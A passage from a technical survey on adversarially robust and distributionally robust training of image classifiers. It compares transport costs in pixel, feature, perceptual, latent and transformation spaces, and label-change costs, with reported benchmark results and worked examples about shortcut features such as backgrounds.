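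This makes their comparison of pixel and feature distance hard to interpret. They used one round and $\gamma=10^4$ for both, and found that feature distance gave better results on unseen datasets. Compared with ERM, the feature version gained 1.7 points on SVHN, 1.9 on MNIST-M and 1.6 on SYN, and lost 1.1 on USPS. All four differences are smaller than the reported spread between ERM runs. The two distances also have different units, so the same $\gamma$ does not constrain the two adversaries equally. With half the squared pixel distance and the reported step size of 1, each step after the first would multiply an image's displacement by about −10,000, unless the code rescaled the distance or clipped the pixels. An exact search at that $\gamma$ would hardly have moved the images.

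The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a dataset of simulated driving scenes. The networks labeled every pixel as road, car, building and so on, and were scored from 0 to 100 on the overlap between predicted and true regions. Each network trained on 900 images from one location in one condition, such as fog or night, plus one round of hard examples with $\gamma=1$.

Networks trained on the highway scenes beat ERM in all 50 comparisons on two unfamiliar towns. For networks trained on the highway at night, the average score rose from 13.1 with ERM to 21.8. Volpi and colleagues attribute the large gains from night scenes to ERM's strong bias towards dark images. But for networks trained on a New York-like city in spring, the average fell from 20.2 with ERM to 17.9, and the score was lower than ERM's in nine of ten test conditions.

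These tests change the style of the images, but none reverses a correlation from the training data. Every MNIST digit has a plain black background, so the network cannot learn to associate particular backgrounds with particular digits. Likewise, the training images in the night-scene test are all dark, so darkness does not predict which pixels are road. The results show that the method helps with some unfamiliar styles, which is a different problem from correcting a classifier that uses the water in the background to identify a bird.

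### Successors that loosened the feature constraint

In *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) argued that the feature cost keeps the new images too close to the originals. They added a term that rewards the adversary for moving the images away from the training data in pixel space.

The term uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on the original data reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unusual image. The adversary maximises

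$$\ell-\alpha\,c_\theta+\beta\,\|x^+-V(x^+)\|_2^2,$$

where $x^+$ is the changed image and $V(x^+)$ its reconstruction. In place of a ball, the adversary has a region of distributions that are close to the training data in feature space and at least a minimum distance away in pixel space. Qiao and colleagues also changed the training procedure: each update of the network on the original data has to work well on the new images too, an approach known as meta-learning.

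| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.83 | 52.72 | 39.65 | 76.94 | 49.29 |
| Feature cost (2018 method) | 35.51 | 60.41 | 45.32 | 77.26 | 54.62 |
| 2020 method without autoencoder term | 37.33 | 61.43 | 45.58 | 77.37 | 55.43 |
| 2020 method without feature cost | 41.36 | 67.28 | 47.94 | 78.22 | 58.70 |
| 2020 method, complete | 42.55 | 67.94 | 48.95 | 78.53 | 59.49 |
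| 2021 extension | 43.32 | 67.38 | 57.14 | 77.39 | 61.31 |

*Accuracy in per cent after training on 10,000 MNIST digits, as reported by Qiao and colleagues and in the 2021 extension.*

Removing the autoencoder term lowered the average by 4.1 points, and removing the feature cost lowered it by only 0.8. Most of the improvement over the 2018 method therefore came from pushing images away from the training data, and limiting their movement in feature space added little. The direction of the push also mattered, because when Qiao and colleagues rewarded plain pixel distance instead of reconstruction error, the average was 55.71%, hardly better than with no such term.

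On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe corruptions, accuracy was 56.1% for ERM, 58.3% for the 2018 method and 65.6% for the complete 2020 method. The gains on SYNTHIA were smaller. When Qiao and colleagues reran the 2018 method on three of the highway conditions, it beat ERM by 1 to 2 points, and the complete 2020 method beat it by 2 to 4 points. Volpi and colleagues had reported average gains over ERM of about 5 to 7 points for the 2018 method on the same conditions.

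*Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021) replaces the autoencoder with random perturbations of the network's hidden features, and learns their average size and spread. It also blends the original and perturbed features, along with their labels. Nearly all the improvement on digits came from SYN, and accuracy fell slightly on MNIST-M and USPS. On MNIST, most of the learned perturbations fell in the background, which is what a semantic method should change, but MNIST backgrounds are blank, so this does not show that the method can separate a bird from the lake behind it.

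Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Few Data to Unseen Domains Flexibly Based on Label Smoothing*, kept the feature cost and softened the labels, moving some of the probability from the true class to the others. They derived the factor of one half in the penalty, then replaced it with the $1/\gamma$ of Volpi and colleagues. Their tests used photographs of defects in magnetic tiles, wood and carpet. On one set of tile defects, the accuracy of a ResNet34 rose from 66.9% to 84.3%. The higher figure is the best test accuracy from 20 rounds of automatic tuning, and they describe no similar search for the baseline. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment measured learning from few examples more than robustness to a shift. Changing $\gamma$ by about 10% in either direction did not change any reported accuracy.

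Later work mostly restricts the kinds of change the adversary can make. For example, *AdvST* (2023) lets the adversary choose only the settings of standard image transformations. *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (2020) is an exception. It still lets the adversary change pixels freely, but adds a term that favours images about which the network is uncertain.

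Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, compared these methods with their own on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained each network on one style and tested it on the other three. Average accuracy was 57.8% for ERM, 61.1% for the 2018 method, 60.2% for the maximum-entropy version, 67.1% for AdvST and 69.5% for their own method. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, the 2018 method beat ERM by only about 1 point, AdvST beat ERM by 9, and their own method reached 54.4%. Their method still penalises feature distance, but like AdvST it moves images only through a set of transformations. Deciding in advance which transformations leave the label unchanged seems to have helped more than measuring distance in features.

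*Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) still uses the test on 10,000 MNIST digits, so the early results remain comparable with recent ones. Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, describe a lottery in which networks trained on artificial variations do well on datasets that resemble those variations and badly on others. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) similarly argues that adversarial methods cannot cover styles far from the training data.

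### Whether feature distance is semantic distance

Pixel distance assigns a high cost to changing a background just because it fills most of the picture. A feature cost removes this defect, because the cost then depends on how strongly the network's features respond to the background.

If every feature vector is reachable, the robust surrogate depends only on the image's current feature vector, its label and the final layer, so it does not depend on what the features represent. Suppose the type of bird matches the background in every training image, and two networks have the same final layer and assign the same feature vector to each training image. One computes its features from the bird and the other from the background. Their surrogates are equal for every $\gamma$, so robust training does not favor the network that uses the bird.

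Real networks cannot produce every feature vector, because pixel values are bounded and a ReLU layer never outputs a negative number. The bird and the background can therefore affect the surrogate differently, but only because of these limits on the feature vectors, and the cost does not make that difference favour the bird.

Changing image content that does not affect the network's features, such as replacing a lake in the background with a forest when the features do not depend on the background, has no transport cost. Such a change cannot raise the loss either, so the adversary gains nothing from it. Any change that raises the loss must change the features, so it has a positive transport cost.

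This can go wrong on Colored MNIST, where a network trained with ERM relies mainly on colour, so changing a digit from red to green moves its features much further than redrawing a 3 as an 8 in the same colour. A ball in this feature space would include many changes of shape before it included a change of colour, although colour is the shortcut.

In the two-feature regression example, suppose a hidden layer multiplies feature $j$ by a learned scale $u_j$, and the final layer multiplies the result by $v_j$, so the coefficient is $\theta_j=u_jv_j$. The squared distance in the hidden layer is then, up to a constant factor, a weighted cost with $a_j=u_j^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $u_j^2-v_j^2$ constant. If $u_j$ and $v_j$ both start near zero, $u_j^2$ therefore ends close to $|\theta_j|$, and the features with the largest coefficients have the highest transport cost.

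ERM gives the core feature a coefficient of 1/6 and the shortcut 2/3, so moving the shortcut costs four times as much as moving the core feature. If the modeller now freezes the hidden layer and retrains the final layer robustly, the equation for the best coefficients gives

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}}{1+\lambda}.$$

The shortcut's coefficient stays four times the core feature's at every radius until both reach zero. A Euclidean cost on the original inputs would have lowered this ratio towards 1. In this example, measuring distance in the trained network's own features is worse than using the raw inputs, because it preserves the relative weight that ERM gave the shortcut.

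This calculation holds the features fixed, but training keeps changing them, which could help. If a network relies on colour, changing a digit's colour raises the loss. Adding recoloured digits with the correct labels would weaken the correlation between colour and label, and the next round would measure distance with features that depend less on colour. But the adversary makes whatever pixel changes raise the loss most relative to their transport cost. In an ordinary network, these may be faint patterns of noise rather than a believable new colour or background. The digit and driving experiments cannot show which would happen, because they contain no such shortcut.

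### Rescaling the features

Rescaling the features can also weaken the adversary without changing any of the network's predictions. Doubling all the features and halving the final layer's weights leaves the class scores the same, but it doubles every feature distance, so every transport cost is four times as large. The gradient with respect to the features halves, and the penalty $\|g\|^2/(2\gamma)$ falls to a quarter.

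Nothing stops this at a factor of two. If the features grow by a factor $s$, the robust surrogate exceeds the ordinary loss by at most

$$\frac{M^2}{2\gamma s^2},$$

where $M$ is the steepest slope of the loss in the original feature space. This goes to zero as $s$ grows. If the network's weights can grow without limit, the lowest value that the robust objective can approach is therefore the same as for ERM. Fixing the radius instead of $\gamma$ does not help, because a ball of radius $\rho$ in the enlarged features is a ball of radius $\rho/s^2$ in the original ones. Any robustness that the method provides has to come from the training procedure, since the optimisation problem itself does not require it.

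Alternating training reduces the problem. Volpi and colleagues leave the gradient of the transport cost out of their weight updates, so no update enlarges the features merely to raise the adversary's transport cost. But the features can still grow as the network becomes more confident, and the same $\gamma$ then sets a different limit in each round. Ridge regularisation discourages this growth by penalising large weights. Volpi and colleagues found that combining it with their method gave better results than ridge alone.

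Freezing a copy of the network and using it only to compute the transport cost would completely prevent rescaling. It would also make the one-term gradient formula correct, because the cost would no longer depend on the weights being trained. But the frozen copy would keep any shortcut it had already learned. In the regression example, freezing the features after ERM gives the ratio of 4.

Normalisation can fix the scale without freezing the features. Dividing the whole feature vector by its typical length prevents the network from inflating all its features at once but doesn't change their relative scales, so the ratio in the example would still be 4. Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation also removes the extra protection that ERM gave the shortcut. This is the same as standardising the inputs in the regression example, where the ratio falls towards 1.6 as the radius grows.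 The model therefore still relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

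## Measuring distance with a separate encoder or generative model

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. If a separate encoder with fixed weights measures the distance, the ball stays the same throughout training, and training cannot weaken the adversary by enlarging the classifier's features. A frozen copy of the classifier would give the same protection, but a separate encoder may not have learned the classifier's shortcuts.

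The drawback of a separate encoder is that it may ignore features the classifier uses, unlike a cost based on the classifier's own features. The adversary can then change them at no transport cost, so robust training at any radius pushes the classifier to stop relying on them. This helps if the encoder ignores backgrounds, but if it ignores beaks, a bird classifier loses a core feature.

In the two-feature regression example, an encoder that leaves the core feature $S$ unchanged and shrinks the shortcut $V$ to a tenth gives $V$ a weight of 0.01 in the transport cost. At $\sqrt\rho=0.1$, the error after the shortcut reverses is 0.56, compared with 2.39 for ERM. An encoder that shrinks both features to a tenth has the same effect as an isotropic cost with ten times the $\sqrt\rho$, and no isotropic cost beat predicting zero in that example. The encoder therefore has to respond less to the shortcut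 than to the core feature, not just compress the input.

For photographs of birds, one could check whether the transport cost favours the core feature by replacing the background in one copy of an image and the bird in another, then comparing how far each change moves the representation. The cost favours the bird only if replacing the background moves the representation less than replacing the bird does.

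### Perceptual distances

A perceptual distance estimates how different two images look to a person. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained classifiers with a distance called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the activations of an image network layer by layer. At each position in layer $l$, it scales the vector of activations to length 1. If $\hat g_l(x)$ denotes the scaled activations and the layer is $w_l$ wide and $h_l$ high, the distance is

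$$d(x,x')=\Big(\sum_l \frac{1}{w_lh_l}\,\|\hat g_l(x)-\hat g_l(x')\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Their training is pointwise, giving each image a budget of $\varepsilon$ in this distance, but $d^2$ could also serve as the transport cost of a Wasserstein ball. One of their attacks moves the image in the direction $(J^\top J)^{-1}g$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the scaled activations with respect to the pixels and $g$ is the gradient of the loss. This is the best direction under a weighted cost with $A(x)=J^\top J$. For small changes, a perceptual distance is therefore a weighted pixel-space cost whose weights depend on the image.

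The distance is computed from the activations of either a separate, pretrained AlexNet or the classifier itself. When the classifier is used, scaling the activations to length 1 prevents it from weakening the adversary by enlarging them.

In a test of the distance against human vision, people saw pairs of images for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Across different kinds and strengths of attack, the average AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

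They then tested the classifiers against attacks not used in perceptual training: small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, slight spatial distortions and recolouring. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they added an attack based on JPEG compression.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, all attacks | ImageNet-100, unmodified | ImageNet-100, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 89.1 | 0.0 |
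| ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8 | 1.0 | 81.7 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 85.0 | 4.0 | 75.3 | 12.3 |
| LPIPS, classifier's own activations | 82.4 | 21.9 | 72.6 | 32.5 |
| LPIPS, separate AlexNet | 71.6 | 27.8 | 75.7 | 25.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Laidlaw and colleagues. "All attacks" counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.*

Perceptual training was much better than ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training against this mixture. On CIFAR-10 it also matched or beat training on all four attacks together, which reached 21.4% at best. The separate encoder did better than the classifier's own activations on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet-100. Its CIFAR-10 result came with a loss of 10.8 points on unmodified images. Against the strongest perceptual attack, no network kept more than 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

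These attacks are meant to be hard to see, whereas a new background is obvious. Raising $\varepsilon$ would admit new backgrounds, but LPIPS averages over positions, so changing a larger region still produces a larger distance. In a layer whose units respond to small patches, replacing a background that fills half the picture alters about half the positions, and replacing a bird that fills a tenth alters about a tenth. If all the altered positions change equally, the squared distance is five times as large for the background as for the bird, as in pixel space. Deeper layers respond to larger regions, so the ratio there may differ, but nothing in the formula makes the distance smaller for the background than for the bird.

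### Attacks on the metric

Perceptual distances are vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to the input, like the networks they are computed from. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, showed that LPIPS can be large for images that look alike and small for images that look different.

One experiment moved photographs as far as possible towards unrelated images while keeping their LPIPS distance from the originals no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. With LPIPS computed from a VGG network, the results were on average 16 times as far from the originals in pixel space as the noisy copies were. Another experiment made pixel changes that were hard to see but raised the LPIPS distance to 3.1 times the average distance between different photographs in the collection.

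Both errors matter when the adversary is limited to a ball. If very different images are close together, the adversary can reach images whose stored labels are wrong. If nearly identical images are far apart, the adversary can't make some tiny pixel changes, so the classifier never trains against them. This may partly explain why the AlexNet version of perceptual training had only 28.7% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.0% for ordinary ℓ∞ training.

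Kettunen and colleagues measured how much the sensitivity of LPIPS varies with direction around a given image. On small images, moving in the most sensitive direction increased LPIPS about 112 million times as much as moving equally far in the least sensitive direction. Their replacement, E-LPIPS, averages the distance over random shifts, flips, and changes of colour and scale, and also modifies the network. A simplified version reduced the ratio to about 26,000, and the full version reduced the factor of 16 in the first attack to 3.

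Newer metrics have similar problems. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, collected 12,227 cases in which all the human raters agreed which of two distorted images was closer to the original. They then altered the closer image until a metric scored the other one as closer. Every metric they tested was vulnerable to changes too small to notice, and changes designed to flip LPIPS's ranking could also flip those of other metrics.

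One remedy is to train the metric against attacks, as in *R-LPIPS* (2023). *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) instead uses the features of CLIP models that already resist attacks. It also describes LipSim, a metric built on a 1-Lipschitz network, whose representation never changes by more than the pixels do. This guarantees that a small pixel change has a small transport cost, but it doesn't prevent very different images from having nearly the same representation, since an encoder with a constant output would also be 1-Lipschitz.

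The same paper reports that distances from large pretrained encoders such as CLIP agree well with human judgements of semantic similarity. This agreement does not establish that an encoder separates a bird from its background, because people notice settings as well as objects and may well find a gull over the sea more like a duck on a lake than like a gull in a forest.

### Latent codes that a decoder turns into images

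Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, restricted the adversary to images and objects that a generative model can produce. They trained robots to act in varied environments, where an environment might be an object to grasp or the scene in front of a camera. An autoencoder compresses each environment $E$ into a latent code $z=g(E)$, a short list of numbers, and a decoder $f$ turns codes back into environments. The transport cost is the distance between codes,

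$$c(z,z')=\|z-z'\|_2,$$

and the Wasserstein ball contains distributions of codes. However far the adversary moves a code, the robot trains on the decoded environment $f(z)$.

The robot's task loss came from a simulator that provides no gradients, so Ren and Majumdar trained a small network $h$ to predict the loss from the code. The adversary moves a code $z$ from its original value $z_0$ by gradient ascent on $h(z)-\lambda\|z-z_0\|_2$, with penalty parameter $\lambda$. Ren and Majumdar also pushed an upper bound on the slope of $h$ towards 0.04. If the bound is 0.04, two environments whose predicted losses differ by 0.2 must have codes at least 5 apart, and moving codes by an average distance of $\rho$ raises the average predicted loss by at most $0.04\rho$. The true loss could rise by more if $h$ predicts it inaccurately.

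This method retrains the autoencoder on the enlarged dataset each round, so the ball changes. Retraining makes rescaling possible again, because the autoencoder can satisfy the slope limit by making its codes larger without changing what they represent. A penalty on the length of the codes discourages such rescaling. When Ren and Majumdar removed the penalty, performance fell in all seven versions of one task, which is evidence that controlling the scale matters.

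That task was to swing up a pendulum using a camera mounted on it. In one experiment, the camera faced a coloured backdrop with a coloured ellipse as the landmark. The 200 training images had landmarks of normal size and position.

| Training images | Normal | Closer to centre | Farther out | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.892 | 0.359 | 0.517 | 0.714 | 0.669 |
| Random pixel noise | 0.892 | 0.357 | 0.499 | 0.699 | 0.681 |
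| Adversarial latent codes | 0.858 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.761 | 0.740 |

*Reward from Ren and Majumdar, where 0 means that the pendulum hangs still and 1 matches a controller that knows its true state.*

In the other experiment, the backdrops were MNIST digits for training and USPS digits for testing. The latent method beat all the image augmentation methods on five of seven digits and was close to the best on the other two. The reward depended on the size of the adversary's moves. For the digit 6, it was 0.842 when each move raised the predicted loss by 20% of its range and 0.514 when each move raised the loss by 50%, compared with 0.733 for training on the original images alone.

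Ren and Majumdar also trained a robot arm in simulation and tested it on 40 real objects. The three policies trained with latent codes picked up 39, 39 and 38 of them. Policies trained on randomly assembled shapes picked up 36 each, and those trained without extra objects picked up 34, 34 and 33.

The landmark images offer some evidence on whether the codes separate relevant from irrelevant features. In early rounds, the adversary changed the landmark's size and position as well as the colours of the landmark and backdrop. In later rounds, it changed mainly size and position. Ren and Majumdar explain that training had made the policy less sensitive to colour, so changing colour no longer raised the loss. Robust training can therefore correct an unwanted sensitivity to a feature when the decoder can vary that feature. But the colours in the training images were random, so the policy could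 never have used them as a shortcut.

A decoder may be unable to vary a shortcut independently if the shortcut always accompanied the core feature in its training data. In the two-feature regression example, the best linear autoencoder with a one-number code reconstructs every example as a multiple of (1, 0.69). $S$ and $V$ therefore always have the same sign in its decoded examples, so the adversary cannot reverse the shortcut at any radius. An autoencoder that compresses a bird and its background into the same few numbers could have the same limitation.

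Recent work replaces the Wasserstein ball with a generative model. *3D-Learning* (2026) argues that Wasserstein problems are hard to solve for deep networks and that limiting how far each example can move can make a model too cautious. It trains a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to learn the worst-case distribution directly, and applies this method to decisions based on a model's predictions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) and *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) also use generative models to define the set of distributions.

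Whether this would help with backgrounds depends on how the method limits the adversary. In the Waterbirds training set, only about 1% of images show a waterbird on land, so a diffusion model that fits the data well would rarely generate one. If the adversary had to stay close to that model, such images would remain rare, even though they expose the shortcut.

### Balls placed directly on representations

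*On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) uses no decoder. Its ball contains distributions over pairs of a representation $z=g(x)$ and a label, where the encoder $g$ is the classifier without its final layer. With labels fixed, the cost is therefore $\|z-z'\|_2^2$, which is Volpi and colleagues' cost without the factor of one half.

Mehra and colleagues keep the encoder fixed when they compute a certificate for an average squared movement of at most $\rho^2$. They minimise the dual bound over $\gamma$, computing the robust surrogate by searching over representations instead of images. This search passes through only the final layer, so it avoids most of the difficulty of searching over pixels.

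If the loss counts errors, the adversary should first move the representations closest to being misclassified. Suppose four correctly classified images need squared moves of 1, 1, 4 and 9 to be misclassified. With $\rho^2=0.5$, the squared moves can total at most 2, which is enough to misclassify two of the images, so the certified accuracy is 50%.

To compare networks whose representations have different scales, Mehra and colleagues divide every distance by the distance needed to misclassify everything. In this example that distance is $\sqrt{3.75}$, so the normalised radius is about 0.37. Rescaling the representation then leaves the certificate unchanged.

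Pixel distance was far too large to give a useful certificate in their tests. A network trained on digits rotated by 0 to 60 degrees reached about 95% accuracy at 75 degrees, although the normalised pixel distance to the new digits was about 5. Worst-case accuracy is already zero at a normalised distance of 1.

They also trained networks on the worst-case representations, updating the encoder during training. They started from Wasserstein matching, a method that brings the representations of different training domains closer together. They trained one set of networks on digits rotated by 0 and 15 degrees, and another on cartoons and sketches from PACS.

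| Unseen test data | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits at 30 degrees | 92.1 → 86.9 | 0.26 → 0.61 | 1.87 → 0.87 |
| Digits at 45 degrees | 65.6 → 54.5 | 1.21 → 1.41 | 3.76 → 1.77 |
| Paintings | 73.2 → 74.2 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 2.63 → 1.53 |
| Photographs | 91.6 → 89.4 | 0.35 → 0.48 | 2.14 → 1.27 |

*Results of Mehra and colleagues before and after adding robust training, at the largest radius they used. The certified loss bounds the loss at the same distance as the test data.*

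The certified worst-case loss in latent space fell by about 40 to 55%, but under real distribution shifts the actual loss rose on all four test sets and accuracy fell on three. With another starting method, accuracy fell on all four, by 3.9 to 10.5 points. Distance also predicted difficulty poorly. Paintings and photographs were at similar distances from the training data, but accuracy on them differed by about 15 points.

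Wasserstein matching penalizes the encoder for keeping features that differ between domains, such as drawing style, but not for keeping a background that appears with the same class in every training domain. The representation would then contain both the object and the background.

### Latent points and realisable inputs

A latent point is realisable if the encoder maps some input to it. Suppose an encoder turns a number $x$ into the pair $(x,x^2)$. The inputs 1 and −1 give (1, 1) and (−1, 1), but no input gives (0, 1), the point halfway between them. An adversary that moves representations freely can still reach (0, 1), where the loss may be high.

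Representations that no input can produce can only make the certificate of Mehra and colleagues too pessimistic. Their classifier computes its answer from $z$, so a bound for every $z$ in the ball also covers the real inputs whose representations lie inside it. They compared the certificate with a search restricted to representations that inputs can produce, and found similar worst-case losses on the rotated digits. This search may still find pixel arrays that don't look like digits, because it only requires that some input produce the representation.

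The guarantee still may not hold for inputs that look close to the training data, because a barely visible change can move an image's representation outside the ball the guarantee covers.

If the classifier takes pixels as input while a separate encoder measures distance, two images with identical codes can have different losses. A bound on the loss at one decoded image therefore does not cover every image with the same code. In Ren and Majumdar's method, the autoencoder may lose details of the real objects the robot encounters, and a bound on predicted loss does not account for those details.

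### Distances over known transformations

One way to avoid unrealisable points is to define the distance by what someone does to an image. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, used no learned encoder. For a family of transformations $T(x,\theta)$, such as colour changes with settings $\theta$, their cost is

$$d_T(x,x')=\min\{\|\theta\|:T(x,\theta)=x'\},$$

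or infinity if no setting turns $x$ into $x'$. The adversary can reach only transformed versions of real images. Doubling the red values and halving the green ones, for example, corresponds to $\theta=(1,-1,0)$ and costs $\sqrt2$, however many pixels change.

Their classifier applies a random transformation to each image before classifying it. If two images are a small distance apart, their randomly transformed versions have nearly the same distribution, so the classifier is about equally likely to be right on both. Averaging over images gives

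$$|\text{accuracy on }P-\text{accuracy on }P_0|\le\psi(\epsilon)$$

for any $P$ within an average distance $\epsilon$ of $P_0$. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in the colour settings, $\psi(\epsilon)=\mathrm{erf}(\epsilon/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma))$. For $\sigma=10$ and an average distance of $\sqrt2$, accuracy can fall by at most 5.6 percentage points. The bound requires no assumption about the smoothness of the network.

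With some random transformations, the certified accuracy does not depend on distance. If the classifier rotates every image's hue by a uniformly random angle, an original and its hue-shifted copy become indistinguishable on average. Kumar and colleagues certified 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under hue shifts of any size. For changes in the strength of the colour channels, choosing one channel at random gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% at any distance.

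The choice of transformation determines which shortcuts this approach can address. Suppose red digits in Colored MNIST occupy only the red channel. Scaling the channels cannot turn a red digit green, because the empty green channel stays empty, so the transport cost is infinite. Rotating the hue by 120 degrees does turn it green, at a cost of about 2.1 radians. Random hue rotation should therefore remove colour as a cue while leaving the digit's shape intact, but choosing it requires knowing that hue is the shortcut. In a task where hue is a core feature, the same rotation would remove useful information.

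The certificate covers real inputs, but only exact transformations of them. Shifting a photograph's hue and then slightly compressing the file usually puts the result at an infinite distance from the original. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed formulas may not suit more complex changes and suggest changes in weather as a future test. Replacing a lake with a forest is even harder to describe with a few settings.

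## Costs that use the labels or the loss

A transport cost based on known transformations requires someone to specify those transformations in advance. Several methods instead set the cost using the training labels or the model's loss, which are available without that knowledge. Some let the adversary change labels and assign a transport cost to each change. Others keep the labels fixed and use them or the loss to decide which input changes should have a high transport cost.

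### The price of changing a label

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, replace the infinite price on changing a label with a number $\kappa$:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\mathbf 1\{y\neq y'\}.$$

Their work extends *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015), which brought Wasserstein balls into supervised learning. They consider linear classifiers with labels +1 and −1. The margin of example $i$ is $m_i=y_i\theta^\top x_i$, which is positive when the classifier is right. For the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, flipping the label raises the loss by exactly $m$, and their formula for the worst case simplifies to

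$$\text{average loss}+\max_{t,\,p}\Big\{t\,\|\theta\|_*+\frac1n\sum_i p_i m_i\Big\},\qquad t+\frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_i p_i=\rho.$$

Here $t\ge 0$ is the amount of budget the adversary uses to move inputs, and $p_i$, between 0 and 1, is the share of example $i$ whose label it flips.

Each unit of budget raises the loss by $\|\theta\|_*$ if the adversary uses it to move inputs, and by $m_i/\kappa$ if the adversary uses it to flip label $i$. Flipping raises the loss more when $m_i/\|\theta\|_*$, the example's distance from the decision boundary, is greater than $\kappa$. The adversary therefore flips labels only on correctly classified examples farther than $\kappa$ from the boundary, starting with the farthest.

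Suppose four correctly classified examples lie at distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from the boundary, $\|\theta\|_*=1$, and the budget is $\rho=0.1$. The average loss before any attack is 0.233.

| $\kappa$ | Best use of the budget | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | Move inputs | 0.333 |
| 5 | Move inputs | 0.333 |
| 2 | Flip 5% of the labels | 0.433 |
| 0.5 | Flip 20% of the labels | 1.033 |
| 0.2 | Flip 50% of the labels | 1.733 |

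With $\kappa=\infty$, this reduces to the earlier formula for regularised logistic regression. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues conclude that ordinary regularisation implicitly treats every label as correct, an assumption they consider untenable in most applications. A finite $\kappa$ also penalises the model for being very confident about any example, because its label might be wrong. For this classifier, any $\kappa$ above 4 has the same effect as an infinite one, because no example is farther than 4 from the boundary.

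Learning is impossible if $\kappa\le2\rho$, because the adversary then has enough budget to flip half of all the labels at random, which leaves them with no information about the inputs. The best model sets every coefficient to zero and has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.693. The last row of the table has $\kappa=2\rho$.

Both conventions are still in use. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* (2024) and *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) use a finite $\kappa$ with more than two classes, while *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) keeps the labels fixed. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) suggests choosing the weight of label changes relative to input changes from domain knowledge or by cross-validation. Cross-validation tests each candidate weight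 on held-out examples from the same dataset, so it can adapt the weight to the noise in that dataset but not to a later shift.

### Wrong labels and changed objects

A finite $\kappa$ protects against annotation mistakes, where an unchanged photograph has the wrong label. The distance between inputs protects against changes to the photograph that leave its label the same. The model cannot learn from either one that replacing a waterbird with a landbird changes the correct label.

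Suppose that replacing a waterbird with a landbird has a transport cost of 3 and changing the label has a cost of 2. The photograph of the landbird then has a total cost of 5 with the correct label, but only 3 if it keeps the label "waterbird". Because the two costs are added, the mislabelled version always has the lower total. The adversary also has no reason to correct the label, because that would lower the loss of any classifier that recognises landbirds. Lowering $\kappa$ therefore doesn't help with the pineapple that keeps the label "goldfinch".

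A cost that solves this problem would have to depend on whether the new label fits the new image. Computing that cost, like computing a distance aligned with the task, would require solving the classification task first.

A finite $\kappa$ doesn't discourage shortcuts either. The gain from flipping a label depends on the example's margin, regardless of which feature produced it, so a network that is confident because of the lake behind a bird is penalised the same way as one that is confident because of the bird's beak.

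### Distances between classes

A single $\kappa$ treats all label changes alike, although an annotator is more likely to confuse a duck with a goose than with a woodpecker. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, define a distance that takes the similarity of classes into account:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\Big(d_X(x,x')^p+W_p(\alpha_y,\alpha_{y'})^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

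where $\alpha_y$ is the distribution of inputs with label $y$. Two labels are close if their examples look alike.

They designed it to compare whole datasets, including datasets with no labels in common, and to predict how well a model trained on one will transfer to another. Computing it exactly can take time proportional to $n^5\log n$ for $n$ examples, so they also approximate each class by a Gaussian, which gives a closed formula for the distance between classes.

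As a transport cost, this distance would give each pair of classes its own $\kappa$. It would not reduce the transport cost of changing backgrounds, because the label term is zero when the label stays the same, and only $d_X$ remains. The distance between classes also includes differences in any shortcut feature. In the two-feature example with labels of +1 and −1, the class means differ by 2 in each feature, so the squared distance between the classes is 8, and half of it comes from the shortcut.

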